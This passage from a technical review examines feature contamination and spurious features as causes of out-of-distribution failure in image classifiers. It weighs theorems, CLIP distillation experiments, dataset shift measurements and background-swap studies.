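Other published results agree. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) studied normally distributed inputs with mean zero, where the quantity to predict depends on only a few directions. Every other direction is a background feature. They proved that with weight decay and fresh examples at each step, the first-layer weights converge to the relevant directions in both ReLU and smooth networks. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) covers data in which every example x with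 label y has a mirror image −x with label −y, as happens when the background is symmetric around zero. Its neurons are leaky ReLUs, which pass on only a small fraction of negative sums. For two such neurons with output weights of opposite sign, the max-margin solutions have first-layer weights that are exact opposites. The pair then computes a linear function, so the asymmetry between positive and negative sums has no effect.

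In this model, ReLU networks therefore absorb only the background features in the training data that have a consistent sign. Subtracting the average from the pixels may not protect a deep network, though, because the outputs of its first ReLU layer are never negative, so any feature they carry to the next layer can have a positive average again.

### Backgrounds that vary during training

In the two-neuron example, b is the same in every training picture, which makes the contamination as strong as possible. Suppose instead that b is 0 in half the pictures and 0.9 in the other half, for cats and dogs alike. The pictures with b = 0.9 reach zero loss first. After that, only the pictures with b = 0 change the weights, and they add only u. The cat neuron ends at about 1u + 0.32v, so at b = −1 a cat scores 0.68 instead of zero. With the logistic loss, Min and colleagues' theorem implies that the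 background's share of the weights would shrink toward zero as training continues.

The strength of each background feature in Zhang and colleagues' model also varies, and can come close to zero. Contamination still occurs because there are many background features and they vary independently. In the simulation, their total strength averages 16 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so almost no training example has little background overall. If the strengths varied together, as they would if a single lamp lit the whole picture, some training examples would have hardly any background, and contamination should be weaker.

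### Balanced classes

The exact cancellation in a linear network requires equal numbers of cats and dogs. If 70% of the pictures show cats, the first steps in the two-direction example move the score's weights in proportion to:

0.7 × (u + v) − 0.3 × (−u + v) = u + 0.4v

The linear network now learns some background too, but the cats reach zero loss first, when the score is about 0.71u + 0.29v. From then on only the dogs affect training, and each step raises the weight on u and lowers the weight on v until the score is u alone. Imbalance therefore invalidates the argument behind Theorem 4.4, but in this example training later removes the weight on the background. This correction doesn't happen in the ReLU network, because the dogs never activate the cat neuron again.

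### The direction of the shift

The test distribution reverses the sign of every background feature, which is a drastic change. If v stands for brightness, b can't be negative, so the worst case is complete darkness (b = 0), where the two-neuron network still gives every animal a score of 0.5 on the correct side.

The two-neuron network does even better in stronger light, where the cat-and-dog app failed. When b is above 1, both neurons respond to every picture, and their background weights cancel, as in a linear network. The score is (1 + b)/2 − (b − 1)/2 = 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog.

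That cancellation depends on the two neurons having equal background weights. Suppose the cat neuron is 0.5u + 0.5v and the dog neuron is −0.9u + 0.1v. This pair also fits the training pictures perfectly. At b = 4, a dog gives the cat neuron a pre-activation of −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and the dog neuron a pre-activation of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The dog therefore scores +0.2, and the network labels it a cat. This is the kind of error that the made-up light rule illustrated, but nothing in the balanced and symmetric model would make training produce such unequal neurons.

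Zhang and colleagues leave more general data distributions, more than two classes and more complicated architectures to future work. Several of the most important conditions here, such as whether the background has a consistent sign and whether opposing neurons share it equally, depend on the data and layers of a real network.

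## Tests of feature contamination in deep networks

The theorems on feature contamination cover two-layer networks and artificial data. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks trained on real images. They had a network copy a good internal representation and tested whether the copy worked on new data. They also looked inside trained networks for signs that core and background features had mixed.

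### Copying a robust network

The *teacher* in most of these experiments was CLIP, an image network from OpenAI that learned from a large and varied collection of pictures with captions. A linear probe on CLIP's representations does unusually well on OOD pictures. The *student* had the same architecture but random starting weights. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the student on the ID training pictures to output the same representation as the teacher, by minimizing the squared distance between the two. This step uses no labels.
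2. Freeze both networks and train a linear probe on each, using the labeled ID training pictures.
3. Score both probes on ID and OOD test pictures.

Methods such as invariant risk minimization try to produce a good representation indirectly, through the loss function, so if one of them fails, the loss function may have been the wrong one. In this test, the student is trained to match the good representation directly. An exact match is possible because the teacher's weights would produce it.

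Five of the teachers were CLIP models of different sizes, and their students trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the ImageNet experiments, the OOD score is an average over five test sets. Camelyon17 is the tumour-detection task from WILDS, iWildCam consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and DomainNet contains pictures in several styles, with sketches as the OOD style.

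| Data | Teacher | Teacher ID | Student ID | Teacher OOD | Student OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50 | 70.37 | 69.85 | 39.42 | 31.63 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN101 | 72.33 | 72.28 | 45.27 | 35.18 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50x4 | 76.18 | 76.25 | 51.45 | 41.40 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50x16 | 80.24 | 79.65 | 60.61 | 48.26 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 79.40 | 73.58 | 57.59 | 37.14 |
| Camelyon17 | CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 98.22 | 98.28 | 92.88 | 89.83 |
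| DomainNet | CLIP-RN50 | 87.02 | 77.91 | 82.58 | 64.78 |
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet | 49.30 | 32.32 | 32.46 | 13.83 |

(RN marks a ResNet and ViT a vision Transformer. The numbers are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam, where they are macro F1 scores, which give every species equal weight and penalize both missed and false detections.)

With the four ResNets on ImageNet, the student's ID accuracy is within 0.6 points of the teacher's, but its OOD accuracy is 8 to 12 points lower. Copying the teacher still improved *effective robustness*, which is OOD accuracy beyond what standard models with the same ID accuracy reach. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the ImageNet test sets, the students closed about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers.

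Zhang and colleagues write that the students match their teachers' ID performance, but in three rows of the table the student is behind on ID data, by 5.8 points for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 9.1 on DomainNet and 17.0 on iWildCam. On iWildCam the student drops about as much as its teacher from ID to OOD data (18.5 points against 16.8), so most of the OOD gap between them already exists on ID data. On DomainNet the student drops 13.1 points and the teacher only 4.4, so the student does generalize worse, but it was already a poor copy of the teacher on ID data. Larger CLIP teachers produced even worse students on DomainNet, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the dataset is too small. The evidence that isn't confounded by poor ID performance therefore comes from the four ResNets on ImageNet and from Camelyon17, where the OOD gap is only 3 points.

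### From the gap to contamination

The argument from these numbers to feature contamination has five steps:

1. The student learned the teacher's representation of ID pictures.
2. That representation supports good OOD performance.
3. Any spurious correlations in the representation should hurt both networks about equally, so they can't explain the gap.
4. The teacher does not owe its advantage to having seen OOD pictures during its own training.
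5. The cause must therefore lie in how gradient training builds features in nonlinear networks, and feature contamination is one way in which this goes wrong.

The first step is weaker than it looks, even where the ID scores match, because almost any account of OOD failure would predict a gap here. A linear probe can classify using only the directions that separate the classes, so two networks can have equal accuracy and different representations. Even a perfect match on every ID picture would not determine the student's outputs on other pictures, just as rules that agree on red pixels can disagree on yellow ones.

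Step 3 overlooks shortcuts that the student finds for itself. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, wherever the animal stands. The student's own estimate of this number from the animal's shape is slightly noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ground (+1 for grass, −1 for sand) matches the animal in 90% of the training pictures. The linear rule with the lowest average squared error is then:

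copied number = 0.8 × shape estimate + 0.16 × ground

On average, a cow on grass gets 0.96 and a cow on sand gets 0.64. The teacher ignores the ground, but the student uses it because it helps predict the teacher's output.

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to a few training pictures of one class, then measured how often adding the pattern to a test picture noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. In training sets of at least 50,000 pictures, one to three pictures with the pattern were enough for the networks to learn the link. The networks were ordinary classifiers, so the result makes shortcuts in the student plausible but doesn't show that they occur.

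For step 4, Zhang and colleagues rely on an experiment that removed near-copies of the OOD test pictures from CLIP's training data and found that most of its robustness survived. Some of the same researchers later re-examined that pruned dataset. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million pictures, still consisted of *renditions* such as drawings and paintings. They then trained new CLIP models on 57 million pictures, either natural photographs only or a random mixture from the web. Test sets of photographs and renditions gave these accuracies:

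| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random mixture | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The ratio of the first two models' accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. CLIP's success on drawings evidently depends on training on many drawings. Its students were trained on few, since the classifier Mayilvahanan and colleagues used to find renditions identifies only about 5,000 ImageNet pictures with high confidence.

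Results on the individual test sets fit this explanation. The CLIP-RN50 student trails its teacher by 13.0 points on ImageNet-R and 10.9 on ImageNet Sketch, both of which consist mainly of renditions. It trails by only 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, whose makers repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure.

Renditions cannot account for everything, because the student also trails by 5.0 points on ObjectNet and 9.1 on ImageNet-A, which contain photographs. The CLIP trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on test sets like these. But it had still seen about 45 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. (ImageNet-A is also a harsh test for the student, since its makers chose photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had misclassified.)

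Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the variety of the training data from its quantity in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% when the training data was almost all photographs, 30.1% when it also included other styles such as clipart and paintings but no sketches, and 44.3% when it included sketches of the tested classes as well. The other styles therefore closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy. This gain would be expected from feature contamination, because a background that varies during training contaminates neurons less. But it may also come from clipart teaching the network about outlines, which are useful for recognizing sketches.

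Zhang and colleagues support step 5 with a small copying experiment, in which a ReLU network learned background weights although its target contained no background information. CLIP's representation probably does contain background information, as their own conjecture about pre-training implies. If so, a student that copies CLIP has to learn background features to match its target, whether or not contamination occurs. The small experiment shows that copying can contaminate a network, but the gap in the large experiment has several other possible causes.

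### Looking for the mixture inside a network

In the most direct test of a background feature, Zhang and colleagues put a brick-red border around CIFAR-10 pictures and shrank the result to the original size. The border is unrelated to the class and leaves the picture inside it intact. The researchers trained one ResNet-32 on the original pictures and one on the bordered pictures, then generated images of what the filters in a late layer respond to. The images from the second network showed clear traces of red.

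So the network built an uninformative colour into its deep features. The images don't show whether this does any harm. Testing that would require changing the border and measuring accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues ran a similar test by brightening a line that appeared in every training picture, and accuracy fell substantially. Zhang and colleagues also trained both networks to resist small deliberate changes to the input, which made the images legible but may affect what a network learns. Their theorems don't cover a border of one fixed colour, or the red pixel.

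Their second kind of evidence is a set of heatmaps, which colour each region of a picture by its contribution to the score for a class. For the student of CLIP-RN50, the object stood out strongly in ID pictures and more weakly in OOD ones. The object also faded when they changed only the style of ID pictures, by a controlled amount. If background and core features share neurons, a change in the background can reduce the neurons' activity and make the object fade. But a network will also give a restyled dog a weak score if it fails to recognize the dog for any other reason, for example because the new style altered textures or outlines that the network needs.

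A few heatmaps are hard to weigh as evidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to get statistics from heatmaps. The method ranks image regions by their importance to a model across a whole dataset, then compares the ranking with that of a second model trained to predict the suspected shortcut. Researchers could apply this method to a background feature if they had images in which the feature varied.

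Zhang and colleagues also checked for activation asymmetry, the first half of their proposed mechanism. In trained ResNets and vision Transformers, activity was near zero for most ImageNet classes and high for only a few. But the later blocks of the ResNet and all blocks of the Transformer showed this pattern even with random weights. It appeared during training only in the ResNet's earlier blocks. This is consistent with the theory, which requires some asymmetry from the start, but the pattern in the other blocks is not evidence of any effect of training.

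Their more quantitative measure is *neuron selectivity*. For each neuron, let M be its average activation for the class that activates it most, and A its average activation over all classes. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

selectivity = (M − A) / (|M| + |A|)

A neuron's selectivity score is 0 if it responds equally to all 1,000 classes, 0.33 if it responds equally to half of them and not to the rest, and 0.998 if it responds to only one. The students' neurons were more selective than those of random networks, and less selective on OOD data than on ID data.

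The measure compares a neuron's outputs across classes, so it doesn't show which features the neuron uses. A neuron that detected cats by anatomy alone would be just as selective as one that also used the light. The drop in selectivity on OOD data is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to background shifts that reduce activation, but in the two-neuron example from the previous section, such a shift leaves selectivity unchanged. The cat neuron outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs when the background b is 1, and 0.5 and 0 when b is 0. Its selectivity is 0.33 in both cases. If b rises to 3, the outputs are 2 and 1, and selectivity falls to 0.14. More generally, lowering all the inputs of a ReLU neuron by the same amount reduces its output to zero for the weaker classes first, which tends to make it more selective. The observed drop could come from shifts that raise activation,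 or from weaker detection of the objects themselves.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a score for how much a single neuron depends on a spurious feature. The researchers found that networks only partially separate spurious features from the rest, and that the degree of separation differs between architectures. In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments, by contrast, largely separate neurons handled the core and spurious features. How much neurons mix features therefore seems to depend on the network and the task.

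Measures designed to detect spurious features can miss contamination. *Deephys* (2023) describes a tool that ranks the classes by how strongly they activate a neuron, once on ID data and once on OOD data, and compares the rankings. For a neuron that responds to grass, cows might rank first in one dataset and camels first in the other, which would give the neuron a high "spurious score". But if a change in the background halves a neuron's response to every class, the ranking stays the same and the score is zero.

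A better test would change only the background, then only the object, and record each neuron's response to both changes. If Zhang and colleagues' theory is right, many neurons should respond to both, and the same background change should push neurons for opposing classes in the same direction.

### Does diverse pre-training separate the features?

If ordinary training mixes core and background features, CLIP's strong performance needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on sufficiently diverse data keeps the uncorrelated features but *linearizes* them, giving each its own direction in the representation. A linear probe could then identify the animal without using the style.

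They tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained a ResNet-50 by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the first three styles and compared it with linear probes on CLIP. They then trained a second linear classifier on each representation to predict the style.

| Network | ID accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Error in predicting the style |
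|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

The CLIP networks do better on sketches than the ERM network, and the styles are easier to separate in their representations. The direction of this difference agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that training on a single domain makes domain information harder to use. But a linear classifier can still identify the style from the ERM network's representation with an error of only 1.02%. The ERM network's styles look mixed in a two-dimensional plot, but such a plot leaves out most of the representation. The comparison also covers only three networks, and the two CLIP networks had probably seen many sketches before.

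In another comparison, a typical ImageNet image activated more of the early neurons in CLIP-RN50 than in its student, although the two models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP uses separate neurons for separate features, but it could also mean that CLIP represents more about each image.

Linear separability is not enough to stop a classifier from relying on a background feature. In Nagarajan and colleagues' example, subtracting the input c from the input c + n gives the background feature n exactly, yet the max-margin classifier still relies on n.

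Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove what is missing. Take a representation of cats and dogs under a dim or a bright lamp. They require that a linear probe trained on certain subsets of the combinations classifies all of them correctly, and gives the same probabilities whichever subset it trained on. With two-valued concepts and logistic loss, the representation must then be a sum:

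representation = animal part + light part

The difference between the cat and dog parts must also be at right angles to the difference between the dim and bright parts. Changing the light then moves every picture's representation by the same amount, in a direction that the animal probe ignores. A representation of this form is also enough for such probes to succeed.

They then measured how close CLIP, DINO and related image networks come to this form. Sums of separate parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. Networks closer to the ideal form were also more accurate on combinations missing from the probe's training data.

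This is the best support so far for the second half of the conjecture, that networks with more linear structure generalize better. But it is only a correlation across networks, and a better network may have both properties for some other reason. The tests also use new combinations of familiar values, such as a known shape in a known colour. Sunlight would be a new value for the cat-and-dog app, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a new value moves the representation at right angles to the animal direction.

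Kempf and colleagues found a case that the conjecture doesn't explain well. They trained CLIP models on very rough "quickdraw" drawings of some classes and on images of every class in other styles. Accuracy on quickdraw drawings was 50.7% for the classes trained in that style and 1.7% for the others. Accuracy on the other classes was this low even though the quickdraw drawings formed a clearly separate cluster in the final representation, which should have made their style easy to read off. When the researchers removed all mention of style from the captions, the cluster moved closer to the other styles, and accuracy on the classes not trained in quickdraw style was 0.7%.

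They traced the failure to earlier layers, where quickdraw pictures shared fewer important neurons with other styles. The models seem to have processed these drawings through partly separate pathways, which can't use what the network has learned about the remaining classes. A test of only the final representation, such as the PACS test, would miss this. For clipart and sketches, generalization was better when the styles shared more features.

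Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested a related idea by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with a second output layer that learned to describe a picture's style. A penalty discouraged correlation between this layer's outputs and the classification layer's. To provide variety, they generated 4,096 pictures in 512 styles without specifying any object class. On 33 datasets, the method beat other ways of fine-tuning CLIP where the data differed most from ImageNet, and performed about the same elsewhere. Forcing the whole network to discard style information did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

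These results favour keeping background information but separating it from the classification. However, the method combines several loss terms with new synthetic images, so the overall improvement can't be used to measure how much the separation contributes. The network was also pre-trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of diverse pre-training.

### Removing the background directions

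In Zhang and colleagues' model, the core features span one subspace of the inputs and the background features another. Projecting every gradient step onto the core subspace prevents contamination because background weights cannot grow. In the two-neuron example, each step for the cat neuron would add a multiple of u instead of u + v, so the neuron would end at u and not respond to the background.

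The developer first has to know the core subspace, and Zhang and colleagues call finding it an open problem. In their model, averaging would partly solve it. Background features have the same average strength in cat and dog pictures, so subtracting the average dog picture from the average cat picture leaves a direction made only of core features. This works because each feature in the model has a fixed direction in the input. In real photographs, a muzzle can appear anywhere and at any size, so the same subtraction produces mostly a blur. A deeper layer may represent muzzles more consistently, but its neurons may already have picked up background features.

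A related method for spurious features edits the representation after training. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that single neurons often encode both core and spurious features, so switching off whole neurons would destroy useful information. They instead train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the representation using more units, few of them active at once, and reconstructs the original from them. They find the units whose activity correlates most with the shortcut, set those to zero, and pass the reconstruction to the unchanged classifier.

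Ahsan and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on pictures of skin tumours in which coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign cases and almost none of the malignant ones. With 25 labelled pictures per group, switching off 1% of the units raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%. On Waterbirds it rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. AlexNet, an older network, also improved on Waterbirds but reached only 41.2%. Accuracy changed little as they switched off more units, up to about 70%. They see this as evidence of a stable separation, though it may also mean that the classifier needs very few of the units.

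The same procedure could in principle remove a background feature such as the lamp's brightness. But the developer would need pictures in which the brightness varies enough to identify the units that track it. The thousand indoor photographs of each animal might not vary enough in brightness to identify the units that respond to sunlight.

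## How much real-world failure comes from each kind of feature

To divide the failures of real models between spurious and background features, researchers would need to know which non-core features changed, whether those features correlated with the label in training, and how much the models relied on them. The last two are hard to determine for photographs and X-rays. Researchers can more easily measure how the data changed, or how the accuracy of many models changed with it.

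### Measured shifts in standard datasets

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift (new values of non-core features) and correlation shift (a changed link with the label) for eleven datasets. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network, usually a ResNet-18, to tell training examples from test examples. The network learns to summarize each picture in eight numbers, and also receives the picture's label.
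2. Estimate how densely the training and test examples fill each part of this eight-dimensional space.
3. Where one density is practically zero, count the difference between the densities towards diversity shift. Where both are high enough, count the difference in label probabilities towards correlation shift.

| Dataset | What differs at test time | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
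| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | Which surroundings go with animals or vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between digit and colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
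| ImageNet-R | Mostly drawings and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to be hard | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 0.01 | 0.49 |

When the test data come from a new camera, hospital or style, nearly all the measured shift is diversity shift. NICO, CelebA and Colored MNIST have correlation shift because researchers arranged the pictures to produce it. These measurements do not establish that background features cause most real failures, because a correlation shift of zero does not mean that every feature's link with the label stayed the same.

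We can't tell from the estimates for Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 whether spurious or background features caused the failures, because the formulas treat all the non-core features of a picture as one combined value. If a new camera gives every test picture a slight green tint, for example, every combination of ground and tint in the test set is new. The diversity shift is then 1 and the correlation shift is 0, even if the cows stood on grass in training and on sand at test time.

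The sizes are also uncertain. For Camelyon17, the standard error is 0.80, and the estimate is above the maximum possible value of 1. When Ye and colleagues tried other networks on PACS, single estimates of diversity shift ranged from 0.49 to 2.68, although correlation shift stayed below 0.02. ImageNet-R contains many drawings, but its diversity shift is surprisingly only 0.06, compared with 0.81 for PACS. One possible reason is that the procedure uses very different density thresholds for the two shifts, so regions between the thresholds count towards neither shift.

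ImageNetV2 has the second-highest correlation shift in the table, although people can hardly tell its pictures from ImageNet's. It has only ten pictures per class, so some of the estimate may be noise. If the correlations between features and the label really changed that much, we might expect models that exploit them to do well on ImageNet and badly on ImageNetV2.

### Accuracy on the line

The models that do best on ImageNet also do best on ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision Transformers. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the models often lay close to a rising straight line. ID accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and for 98.4%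 on satellite pictures from later years. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it accounted for 88% among models pre-trained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch.

Many researchers took lines on which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. In Nagarajan and colleagues' example with two noisy features, using the spurious feature raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the correlation reversed. Models that relied on the spurious feature to different degrees would therefore form a falling line. If real models form a rising line, they can't differ mainly in how much they rely on such features.

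But a feature that harms every model equally doesn't change whether the line slopes up or down. Suppose 20% of the test pictures show animals on unusual ground, and every model gets all of these wrong but keeps its ID accuracy on the rest. A model with 90% ID accuracy then has 72% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has 76%. OOD accuracy still rises in a straight line with ID accuracy, although the spurious feature lowers the two models' accuracy by 18 and 19 points.

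Relying on a background feature doesn't improve ID accuracy, so two models with the same ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found this on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. The hospitals in the dataset differ largely in how they stain and photograph tissue. Heavily altering the training images at random reduced the spread, as we would expect if some models depended on stain colour. However, a spurious feature that adds no predictive information beyond the core features could cause the same spread, so this result doesn't show which kind of feature was responsible.

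The test closest to the cat-and-dog app used CIFAR-10 pictures with altered brightness. Across 519 models, ID accuracy accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy on these pictures. Models with higher ID accuracy were therefore usually more accurate on the altered pictures too, but the 94% figure doesn't show how much accuracy they lost or whether brightness was independent of the class in training.

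### Test subsets where better models do worse

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports several datasets with falling lines, where OOD performance drops as ID performance rises. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rising line for a whole OOD test set can also hide falling lines for some of the kinds of examples mixed together in it.

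Their method, OODSelect, searches for such examples. The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record which OOD examples each one classifies correctly. They then fix a subset size and look for the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights with gradient steps. They choose the subset using one group of models and measure the correlation on another.

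The next table shows the largest subsets they list with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD data | Examples | Subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
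| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

On PACS, the largest such subset had only 250 of 3,929 pictures. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation.

Using rank correlation leaves the conclusions of Salaudeen and colleagues unchanged for the X-rays but not for hospital 5, although they write that it changes none of them. For hospital 5, the rank correlation is about zero or positive for every subset of 20,000 examples or more, so a minority of models with unusual accuracies probably produces the negative figure there. In the conference proceedings, their abstract is also fairly cautious, with the wording that the rising line "can be" an artifact of aggregation, where another version has "is often".

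The subset sizes don't show how many examples a spurious feature affects. Suppose we test a weaker and a stronger model on 100 pictures. Both are right on 70, only the weaker one is right on 10, and only the stronger one is right on 20, so the stronger model wins 90 to 80. If we remove 15 of the pictures that only the stronger model gets right, the weaker one wins 80 to 75. The remaining subset contains 85% of the test, but the weaker model does better on only ten of its pictures.

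Wrong labels could also produce a falling line. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a wrong label about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model that is right 70% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against general difficulty and label noise as explanations by showing that the most often misclassified examples give a correlation near zero. But this check is weak, because an example that every model misclassifies can't contribute to a correlation of either sign.

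Vision-language models, which the researchers tested without training them on the ID data, provide a better argument. On the same subsets, their correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have hurt the better vision-language models too, so the falling lines probably depend on what the other models learned from the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, since these models may have seen the test examples during pre-training, and the ID data may be as unfamiliar to them as the OOD data.

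When models with higher ID accuracy do worse on a subset of OOD examples, a spurious feature is the natural explanation, because relying on one can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Feature contamination is another possible explanation, because it could make models that learn more of the core features also depend more on background features. In Terra Incognita, the selected examples include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest look more like the training data. Infrared pictures in the training data could have been mostly of certain species, or just uncommon. The subsets are evidence that something in the ID data causes the better models' errors, but they don't show which kind of feature it is.

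### Changing only the scenery

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds directly by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of its own class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions have the same pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of the link between object and background. Networks trained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the background was random, and networks trained on only the nine classes lost 13 to 22.

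That loss shows that the networks depended on a spurious feature. The scenery came from the same kinds of pictures as the training data, so only its pairing with the objects was new. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found some scenery that made a network answer with the scenery's class. More accurate networks tended to lose less, even though they were also better at guessing the class from scenery alone.

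*Inference Dynamics*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, still uses these pictures. It pairs versions in which the object has the same pixels, position and size, so only the surroundings differ.

To vary how badly an object matches its background, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 empty scenes and measured the distance between the object's class and the scene's original class. They treated two classes as close if ten trained classifiers use similar internal weights to recognize them. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the closest pairings and the most distant.

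This again points to a spurious feature, since the scenes stay the same and only their match with the object changes. But accuracy rose with distance on a minority of scenes, mostly human-related places. The smooth decline also disappeared when the researchers measured distance with an English word hierarchy or CLIP's text representations.

In one vision Transformer, most of the extra errors on images with mismatched backgrounds came from images in which few patches indicated the correct object. Mismatched scenery seems to weaken a network's response to the object as well as compete with it. Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps also showed a weaker response to objects when the style changed, which they attributed to feature contamination. The Transformer result suggests that this weakening can also occur with a spurious feature.

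### Plain and unfamiliar backdrops

Bersch and colleagues also put objects on black, white or random-noise backdrops, which lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. This loss is harder to classify because the backdrops remove scenery that helped as a spurious feature, but they are also unfamiliar, and cutting out the object may itself lower accuracy. The three backdrops look very different but gave similar results, so the missing scenery or the cutting probably matters more than the novelty of any one backdrop.

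Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the altered pictures, so their results separate the cases better. The rows below are networks trained on the same number of pictures, and the columns give their accuracy on test pictures with different backgrounds.

| Scenery in training | Same class | Random class | Wrong class | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 63.2% |
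| From a random class | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 74.9% |
| Always black | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% | 84.2% |

In the first row, scenery is a spurious feature. Compared with same-class scenery, black backdrops lower accuracy by 10.6 points and random scenery lowers it by 20.2. About half of the loss therefore occurs when the scenery becomes uninformative, and the rest when it is associated with the wrong class.

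In the second row, scenery is a background feature because the researchers chose it independently of the object. This network had never seen a black backdrop, yet it did slightly better on black than on the scenery it was trained on. Black may make the object easier to see, so the result doesn't show that every new backdrop would be harmless.

In the third row, a background feature does serious harm. The backdrop, like the red pixel, never varied in training, and accuracy then fell from 84.2% on black backdrops to 35.9% on random scenery. The difficulty of recognizing objects in cluttered scenes explains only part of the fall, because the network in the second row reached 71.5% on the same pictures.

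The black-trained network must have learned some link between scenery and class, because it did better on same-class scenery than on wrong-class scenery. Scraps of scenery probably remained around some training objects, since Xiao and colleagues removed badly cut objects by hand only from the test set. But a misleading correlation can't explain why this network scored 24 points below the one trained on random scenery even on same-class scenery, where the link should have helped.

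The result doesn't show that feature contamination is the mechanism. Training only on objects against black backgrounds never requires a network to separate an object from its surroundings, and Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't cover features that never vary. The setup is also extreme, since few training sets consist entirely of cut-out objects.

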